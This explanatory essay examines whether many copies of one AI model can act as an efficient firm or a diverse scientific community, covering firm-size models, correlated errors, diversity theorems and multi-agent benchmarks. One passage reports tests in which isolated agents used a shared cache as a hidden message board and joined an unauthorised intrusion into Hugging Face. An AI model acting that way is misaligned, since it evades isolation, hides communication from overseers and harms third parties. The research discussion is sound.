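Imas and colleagues treat competence and coordination separately to work out when a firm of AIs would keep growing. *Competence* is how good the workers are at their tasks, while *coordination* covers whatever helps them work together, including easy communication, shared norms and few conflicts of interest.

In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. Its competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, a kind of average that a low score pulls down sharply. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A writer with the opposite scores also has 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5.

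Imas and colleagues call this gain *mosaic intelligence*. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would have a competence of 3, more than any of these people alone but less than their team. Combining copies of that AI would leave competence at 3, because they all have the same skills.

If the firm has *m* workers, then

output per worker = *L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y∗* ÷ (1 + *m*)

The second factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly for the first few workers and then levels off. Its strength is φ, which Imas and colleagues set at 7/4. The third factor is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and *y∗* is the workers' average coordination. The final division by 1 + *m* accounts for each worker having to split their attention among more colleagues.

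The size that gives the highest output per worker follows from a little calculus. Taking logarithms gives

ln(output per worker) = ln *L* + φ*m*/(1 + *m*) − (1 − *y∗*) × ln(1 + *m*)

As *m* increases, the right-hand side changes at the rate φ/(1 + *m*)² − (1 − *y∗*)/(1 + *m*). At the peak this rate is zero, so φ/(1 + *m*) = 1 − *y∗*. The best size is therefore

*m∗* = φ/(1 − *y∗*) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula because ln *L* is the same for every *m*. If workers become twice as competent, a firm of six and a firm of six hundred both double their output, so the best size stays the same.

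The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units as two firms of six, but 57.2 as one firm of twelve. The example also includes coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 for coordination. Adding one coordinator to a balanced team of six raises the average coordination score to about 0.78 and the best size to seven. If everyone scored 0.97 for coordination, the best size would be about 57.

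| Coordination (*y∗*) | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size, relative to *y∗* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.66 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 2.07 |
| Above 1 | No limit | No limit |

As the coordination score rises from 0.75 towards 1, the best firm size grows from six workers without limit, while output per worker only about doubles. A small improvement in coordination could therefore reorganise an industry without making it much more productive.

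If the score is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, though the gain can be slow. At a score of 1.05, each doubling of an already large firm raises output per worker by about 3.5 per cent.

### How hard is it to get past 1?

Under this formula, a large firm's total output grows roughly in proportion to *m* raised to the power *y∗*, so *y∗* has much the same role as λ in a research field. In the earlier example of a hierarchy that loses 10 per cent at each rank, useful work grows ninefold whenever the workforce grows tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.95.

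If copies passed every instruction on perfectly, the exponent in that example would rise to 1. In the formula, a firm of a million copies would then produce less than 0.2 per cent more per copy than a firm of a thousand. Removing friction can therefore bring a firm to the threshold but not past it. To go further, workers have to keep making each other more productive as their number grows, for instance when one instance's discovery helps all the others. So Patel's claims about merged knowledge matter more here than Dai's about shared aims.

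In experiments that Imas and colleagues cite, the output of AI teams grew with an exponent of only 0.48 to 0.68. If φ is 7/4, the best firm would then have about two to four copies. Imas and colleagues add that the measurement understates the value of AI teams, because it doesn't count how much sooner a team finishes.

### Four kinds of AI workforce

Imas and colleagues add AI copies to an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Anyone can rent a copy at a fixed price, and wages are measured in units of that price. Firms can sell to a deep market, which buys any amount at one price, or to a niche market with limited demand.

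The weakest AI, called *minimal AGI*, at least matches the average person's competence and coordination when working alone. It doesn't beat the best people at every task, and its coordination is below 1. Its firms work best with about seven copies. All 14 people keep their jobs, but cheaper output lowers the specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

*Supercompetent AI* beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than minimal AGI. Each copy produces more, yet the best firm still has about seven copies. Human coordinators now earn more than specialists, 0.48 compared with 0.39, because they raise the output of very productive copies.

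*Supercooperative AI* has a coordination score above 1 but does not beat the best people at every task. As demand in the deep market grows without limit, production there concentrates in one giant AI firm. The niche market is too small to support such a firm, so human and mixed firms survive there, although some coordinators lose their jobs.

*Artificial superintelligence* beats everyone at both tasks and at coordination, with a coordination score above 1. One giant firm again serves the deep market. The specialists still have work in the niche market, but the coordinators have none. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes an AI around the threshold, and that they did not study what happens to jobs if it keeps improving.

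Firms don't always grow as AI gets better. If copies are more competent than people but worse at coordinating, replacing people with copies lowers the firm's average coordination and reduces its optimal size. Far above the threshold, the giant firm can also shrink, because it needs fewer copies to produce everything its customers will buy.

Imas and colleagues say several times that these are results of a model, not forecasts, and they describe the formula as a little ad hoc. They expect that, in reality, regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts will prevent one firm from taking over. The numbers are only illustrative, since many human firms have far more than seven employees.

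The finding that competence doesn't affect size also depends on defining competence separately from coordination. In practice, the same ability can affect both. A model that gets better at reading other people's code can do more work alone, and it also needs fewer explanations from colleagues, which should raise its coordination score.

The model also assumes that a firm can always split without losing anything except scale. Twelve coders can work as two firms of six because customers don't need the two firms' products to fit together. Ten thousand agents trying to prove one theorem can't split this way. Their company might accept low output per agent to get the proof sooner, as OpenAI apparently did with Navier–Stokes.

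### Same weights, different contexts

Copying an AI's complete working state has an advantage over briefing new employees. When one instance has spent a day on a problem, a company can start ten more with all the same information.

However, copying one state into many instances is much easier than merging many states into one. After the instances have worked on different things, one way to combine their findings is to have an instance read everything the others have written.

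If a thousand instances each accumulated 100,000 tokens of notes and reasoning, and every instance read everything, each would read 100 million tokens and the group would read 100 billion. With ten thousand instances, the group would read 10 trillion, about 77 times as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. Reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one, but long inputs still greatly reduce how much the same chips can write, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell chips. Long contexts also make it harder to pick out the few facts that matter.

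A large firm of copies would therefore have to summarise, as human managers do. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) adapts Coase's idea, using the term *contextual transaction cost* for the cost of making information usable by another agent. This includes computing and delay, details lost in compression, gradual changes in meaning, and checking. Liu warns that agents treat compressed summaries as authoritative. Adding agents helps only if the gains from specialising, working in parallel, trying different approaches and checking each other exceed these costs and the ordinary cost of computing.

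None of these costs requires a conflict of aims, so they would remain in Dai's firm of perfectly loyal workers. Agents can reduce them by keeping a shared record and reading only the parts they need. In Liu's simulations and trials, agents organized this way did better than agents that imitated human teams and lost information in handoffs. But an agent can look something up only if it has some reason to think the information exists.

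Patel expects AIs to solve the problem by exchanging internal representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a note to the same essay, he considers the possibility that firms will want their AIs to keep communicating in tokens. Stating an idea briefly forces the sender to work out what is important, so some compression may be useful.

### Different jobs, different aims

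The economist Robin Hanson doubted that copies would keep the same values for long. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that the values of parts of a large system may change as those parts adapt to different circumstances, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. This fits biology and human history, where the parts of one brain or the members of a small team share values much more closely than species or nations do.

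Shulman proposes replacing copies before they change. Hanson replied that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies learn different things from different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Dai thinks this is a bigger problem for emulations than for AI. To get the best emulation for every job, a firm has to copy different people, who want different things. Copies of one AI could probably specialise without changing their aims.

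Dai's reply is plausible for what training puts into the weights. But companies also specialise instances by giving them different instructions. One instance may have orders to find faults in a program and another to finish it by Friday. The two can conflict much as a safety inspector and a sales manager do, even though their weights are identical.

Hanson also pointed out that people or AIs with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. Dai remained somewhat unsure of his own argument because of this remark, though he could not find where Hanson had explained what else hinders coordination. The costs Liu describes are good candidates for these other obstacles.

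Even when copies share an aim, it may not be their owner's. Imas and colleagues describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents discovered a shared software cache and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, based on false beliefs about how the tests would be graded, and 700 of the agents took part, without being asked, in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

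Patel sees a similar conflict at the top of the firm. The AI executives would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Even without conflicts among the workers, the owners would find the firm harder to supervise.

### When every manager makes the same mistake

Replacing thousands of managers with copies of one executive removes disagreements that waste time, but also those that catch errors. Suppose each of 30,000 managers has a 1 per cent chance of making a particular mistake. If their judgements are independent, about 300 will make it, and the other 29,700 may notice. If they are perfect copies with the same information, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody makes the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. The average number of mistakes is the same in both firms, but if the copies make the mistake, nobody in their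 firm sees anything wrong.

Real copies would not agree so perfectly, because their contexts would differ. A firm could also use several models or tell some instances to argue against the plan. Either step would reduce the unity that made copies attractive.

Patel relies mainly on the market to correct large errors. He argues that a firm needs profits and losses as an outside measure of whether its internal plans work, and that a firm that grows too large may lose touch with this measure. He therefore doesn't think one company will inevitably take over the economy.

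Dai and Shah disagreed about whether a giant firm could recreate this test internally. Shah worried that its divisions would no longer compete with outside firms and would all survive or fail together. Dai replied that each division could keep separate accounts, and the chief executive could close one that lost money. Shah still worried that a division might be the only producer in its field, leaving the firm with nothing to replace it, though he was not sure this would happen.

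Cheaper coordination inside a firm also doesn't guarantee that firms will grow. By Coase's rule, they would grow only if AI reduced the cost of organising work internally by more than it reduced the cost of buying it, and AI could reduce both. Hanson thought that emulations could get most of Shulman's gains cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade, with each copy agreeing to its terms before it existed. An AI that can brief a copy of itself in seconds may also be able to compare a thousand suppliers and draft a contract with the best one.

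## Do many copies of one model make a scientific community?

A firm usually works better when its members agree about what to do. A scientific community also needs members who disagree, because nobody knows in advance which approach to a hard problem will succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents, and most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. A few, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing it, and later evidence showed that the continents do move. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) uses this case to argue that a community can benefit when some members pursue a theory even though the evidence favours its rival.

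If a thousand copies of one model read the same evidence, they would probably favour the same theory. Whether they could still work like a scientific community depends on how much their ideas and mistakes differ, and on whether someone can make them differ more.

### Dividing researchers between rival approaches

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising, so each chemist chooses them. If that method fails, the community never finds the structure.

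In one version of his model, the probability that *n* workers succeed with a method is

*P*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the probability that the method would work with unlimited labour, and *k* is how quickly extra workers bring the method close to that limit. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods will succeed. With *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

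*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the two methods have limits of 0.5 and 0.3, and *k* is 0.1. The best division puts 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the other, which gives the community a 79 per cent chance of success. If all 100 use the better method, the chance is 50 per cent. The first 50 chemists bring that method close to its limit, so the other 50 add almost nothing. This is one form of the diminishing returns that λ describes for whole fields.

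Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Some will switch to the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. They settle at 63 to 37, and the community's chance of success is again about 79 per cent. As a group, these selfish chemists do far better than the high-minded ones who each chose the method most likely to be right.

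Copies of a model whose only goal is to find the answer would all use the same method, like the high-minded chemists, unless somebody told some of them to use the other one.

### When sharing every result does harm

Copies can also share results much faster than people, but Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, shows how sharing results quickly can backfire. In one example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

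Suppose the new treatment is better, but both optimists are unlucky and get mildly discouraging results. This would happen 16 per cent of the time. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56, and she would have tried again.

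Zollman simulated groups of researchers connected in different ways, running each simulation 10,000 times. Groups in which researchers saw only their two neighbours' results reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. When he tested every possible network of six researchers, four of the five most reliable had the minimum number of links needed to connect everyone.

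The benefit of limited sharing depends on the problem being very hard. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that in Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With six researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51 per cent shrank the benefit to about two percentage points, and at 53 per cent it disappeared. The benefit also shrank when groups were larger or collected more data at a time. They conclude that telling scientists to communicate less is bad advice.

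A company with thousands of agents and large experiments will often be outside the range where sharing does harm. But Rosenstock and colleagues agree with Zollman that it helps if different beliefs survive for a while, and copies may not start with different beliefs. The four researchers' average estimate is 0.4975. Four copies that all started with that estimate would choose the old treatment and never test the new one, however much they communicated.

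### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns problem-solvers who take turns improving an answer until nobody can improve it further. Different solvers get stuck at different answers.

Suppose a problem has four possible answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Solver A can improve the two worst answers but gets stuck at 3. Solver B can only improve a 3 to a 4.

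| Starting answer | Where A ends | Where B ends | Where A and B end together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4 |

A is the better solver, but ten copies of A still average 3.25, while A and B together always find the best answer.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that none always finds the best answer alone, and that for every answer short of the best, at least one available solver can improve it. It also assumes that one type of solver is best on average. Under these assumptions, a large enough team picked at random will beat an equally large team of the top performers from a much bigger pool. If the pool is big enough, the top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck on the same answers. A large enough random team includes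 every type, so at least one member can improve any answer short of the best.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly amount to its conclusion. They guarantee that a team with every type will succeed, and the "expert" team that this team beats consists of clones. She also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulations' results.

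Thompson's point about clones is a good reason not to apply the theorem to human experts, who differ from one another even when they are all excellent. It is less of a problem for AI, because a company can build a team from copies of its best model. The theorem's weak point for AI is its assumption that some member of the team can always improve the current answer. If every available model gets stuck on the same answer, mixing models will not help.

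### What another opinion is worth

When several workers answer the same question, the benefit of asking more of them depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The best-known result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

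If three people vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), the majority of 14 such advisers would be right about 94 per cent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

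Voters are independent if knowing that one is mistaken doesn't change the chance that another is. If all voters always make the same mistakes, a thousand of them are right as often as one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading advice from three AI models, gives a formula for cases in between, under some simplifying assumptions about how the votes are related. With a correlation of 0.3, its three voters would be right 73 per cent of the time, and more than half the gain from voting would be lost.

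For larger groups, statisticians use a formula from survey sampling. Suppose *n* estimates each have variance *s*², and any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As the number of copies *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent opinions approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the copies. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent opinions, and a million would count as hardly any more.

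| Correlation (*r*) | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula applies to pooling judgements on the same question, not to dividing up work. If a thousand copies each test a different chemical, they do a thousand tests, even if they would all have picked the same chemical as the best.

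### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and a different set of about 12,000 questions, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

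Random guessing is a weak baseline because question-writers include wrong answers that are meant to look right, and people fall for them too. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the same questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compares groups of models with groups of people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 people had also judged this, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. On this and two similar tests, ten people counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, though that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

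If the nine models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of the pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Using models from different developers made surprisingly little difference. Two models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Some shared "errors" may be cases where the models read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes.

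*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from how Spiro measures errors. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so errors can be highly correlated even if nobody has reasoned badly.

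The human figures also show the formula's limits. At a correlation of 0.2, a million human forecasters would count as only five independent ones, but nobody would expect five scientists to replace a million. This is because a scientific community gets most of its results by having people do different things rather than by voting.

Copies of one model are usually more alike than different models are. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran up to 30 copies of small open models on the same questions. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies that only rechecked their own work produced about as much variety as six equally common answers. After copies read each other's answers, the equivalent number fell to 1.8. This looks like the loss of variety that worried Zollman, but the teams were about equally accurate whether or not they read each other's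 answers. Mixing models from three developers raised the limit on variety by about half.

Copies of stronger models varied even less in their answers. This is partly a good sign, because copies that are usually right will usually agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna's main measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it overstates how much is lost when copies agree.

### How alike are their ideas?

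Research also needs new ideas, where there may be no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists, with a similarity of 1 indicating the closest match. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82.

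In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. The answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found several problems with this evidence. Answers to the same request look similar partly because they share a topic. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some real sameness, but less than their comparison with unrelated requests had suggested.

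The metaphors didn't really form two groups either. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found that 90 per cent used a river, 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest used many different metaphors, each of them rare. These rare metaphors matter more for research than whether there were two groups, because a coordinator can ask for ideas that a model rarely produces but not for ideas it never produces.

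Neither paper compares the models with people, who have also long described time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that included people and found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

### The case for a collective of different models

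In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that AI developers should stop concentrating on a single best model and build communities of different ones. They rely on work by Kitcher, Zollman, and Hong and Page, and on the history of science. For example, most doctors believed for decades that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. A few people kept looking, and by 1984 they had strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. A more uniform community might have abandoned that research completely.

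They also argue that reliability and originality conflict. Few researchers have both, because careful ones miss bold ideas and bold ones are often wrong. A community can include both kinds, which should be easier for AIs than for humans because models with different methods don't come to dislike each other.

Singer and Garzino Demo do not think it is enough to tell a model to criticise its own work. If its training data left out a chemical reaction, its self-criticism will probably miss that reaction too. They suggest three ways to make agents differ: more randomness in how a model picks its words, instructions to reason from different perspectives, and different training data or designs. They expect the last to produce the deepest differences.

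Singer and Garzino Demo's historical examples are all successes, which makes diversity look better than it would if they had also counted the unpopular ideas that wasted time. They also have no experiments comparing diverse AI communities with uniform ones. Kohli's results suggest that buying models from seven developers doesn't provide much independence. But those models probably had similar designs and overlapping training data, and Singer and Garzino Demo want models that differ much more, so the results don't refute their proposal. Few such models are as capable as the leading ones, though, so a company might have to give up some capability to get diversity.

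### Can one model supply the differences?

A company that wants its copies to differ may not need a different model, because copies diverge as their contexts diverge. Singer and Garzino Demo themselves say that instructions can also give copies usefully different perspectives. One copy might analyse a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist.

Small changes in instructions do not seem to make models' answers much more varied. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness, but the nine models still counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues tried more adventurous ways of asking 15 models for metaphors, such as telling them to avoid what most language models would say. The most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per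 cent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

These were short tasks, and nobody gave the models different evidence. A copy that has run its own experiments for a week should differ from the other copies more than one whose prompt just opens with a different sentence. Developers can also train copies further on different material, which changes their weights. The more they do this, the more the copies become separate models, and what they have learned becomes difficult to merge, which is the problem Hanson raised about firms.

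Copies have a clearer advantage in pursuing unpopular approaches. A human scientist who spends ten years on an idea that fails may struggle to find another job, so it takes someone stubborn, ambitious or unusually secure to run that risk. A copy has no career to protect, and it doesn't have to believe in an approach to work on it. Even if a thousand copies all agreed that a method had a 5 per cent chance of success, a hundred of them could still work on it full time.

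Kitcher illustrates the best division of labour by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who can send every scientist wherever they are most useful. An AI company is in roughly this position. In Kitcher's model, when a method is nearly useless until many people work on it, a large community of scientists competing for a prize can get stuck on another method, because nobody gains by switching alone. His remedy is to have laboratory heads who take their staff with them when they switch, and an AI company could do the same by reassigning 500 copies together.

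But the monarch also has an "unerring eye" for the merits of each theory, which no company has. A company can assign only the approaches that somebody has listed. If another copy of the same model writes the list, it will usually leave out ideas that the model rarely produces.

### When one success is enough

Shared mistakes matter less when somebody can check the answers. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, nobody needs to vote on it, and the company can discard the failed attempts and keep the one that works. This is part of why mathematics suits large batches of AI attempts, such as the batch behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026.

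If each attempt has probability *q* of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of five thousand will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same attempts would almost always choose a wrong answer or none.

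Variety still matters even when answers can be checked. Suppose a company has a hundred problems, and a model's average chance per attempt is again one in a thousand. If every problem has that same chance, a thousand attempts at each should solve about 63 of them. If the model instead has a one-in-ten chance on one problem and no chance on the other 99, the average is the same, but a thousand attempts at each will solve only one. More copies help only with problems that the model has some chance of solving.

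Much of science is also hard to check. Kitcher's molecule model assumes that everyone can recognise a correct structure, but geologists argued about continental drift for decades. When a thousand copies propose explanations and no quick test can separate them, somebody has to choose which to test with expensive experiments. If copies of the same model make that choice, the problem of correlated errors returns, and a shared mistake can keep the right explanation from ever being tested.

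## How well do teams of AI agents perform in controlled tests?

Economic models and calculations about shared mistakes both suggest that ten AI agents will usually achieve less than ten times as much as one. Experiments can show how much less, and whether a team ever does worse than one agent. The teams tested are tiny compared with the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, but researchers can compare them fairly with a single agent, which is hard to do for a large project.

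Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams with four designs:

- In an *independent* team, agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, one agent, called the orchestrator, divides the work, then checks and combines what the others send back.
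- In a *decentralised* team, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its other members can also message each other.

The experiment used nine models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, three of Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The tasks came from six benchmarks in which an agent has to take several actions and respond to the results. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

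| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Decentralised teams did 9 per cent better than single agents on web research and 6 per cent better on office tasks. Hybrid teams did best of the team designs on the Minecraft tasks, but still did 39 per cent worse than a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

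The finance tasks divide easily. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news about regulators while another reads the company's official filings and a third examines its operations. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and didn't have room to do each in depth.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

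### How far do these results reach?

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping much once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 90 per cent of the time can't improve by 81 per cent. The threshold's prediction was also right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks.

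They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Once they accounted for having only six benchmarks, their estimate of how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves was no longer significant. The clearly significant result was that teams do well on tasks where a single agent also does well. The Minecraft tasks are sequential, and the single agent's score on them is above the threshold, so it is hard to tell which of the two made teams do badly.

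The researchers' formula for predicting performance also became less accurate when they added benchmarks. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary by Kim and Liu (2026) on Google's research blog, reports that the formula explained about 51 per cent of the variation in the earlier version, which had four benchmarks and 180 combinations. With six benchmarks, it explained 37 per cent. It still picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations held back to test it, so it seems better at ranking designs than at predicting how well each will perform.

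All nine models are now old. Kim and colleagues also tested newer ones, but only on web research, where the designs ranked in much the same order. The 81 per cent gain and the 70 per cent loss may not be the same for the leading models of late 2026.

The budgets were also very small. A whole team had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, while each agent in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about 13 million. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, each a step of reasoning and response, grew faster than the number of agents, roughly as

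turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. A total of 4,800 tokens would allow only about 31 tokens per turn over 157 turns. Kim and colleagues warn of a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, but a ceiling that comes from running out of tokens should rise when a company allows more tokens.

The study also varied team size from one to nine agents, using two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents. The stronger one peaked with fewer agents in decentralised teams and gained little beyond five agents in centralised teams.

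### What does it mean to amplify errors 17 times?

Kim and Liu write that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while centralised teams kept the factor to 4.4 because the orchestrator caught mistakes before passing them on. The 17.2 figure is the most quoted number from this experiment.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra computational work came from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' records of their work. Independent teams did not fail 17 times as often as single agents. They failed 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for single agents, or about 1.2 times as often. After Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the designs, this measure of extra work did not on its own significantly predict how well a team performed.

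Agents in the independent design also had little chance to correct each other. The final step included no vote or check for contradictions, so one agent's mistake could go straight into the answer. A company could run agents separately and still compare their answers at the end.

Having an orchestrator reduced some kinds of error. Single agents forgot something they had already established in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for centralised teams. But more elaborate arrangements introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

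### Does a team win by cooperating or by thinking more?

A team can beat a single agent just by using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, Anthropic's system for answering complex questions. Its team of agents did 90.2 per cent better than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Measuring how much of the gain came from teamwork would require testing a single agent with 3.75 times its usual token budget.

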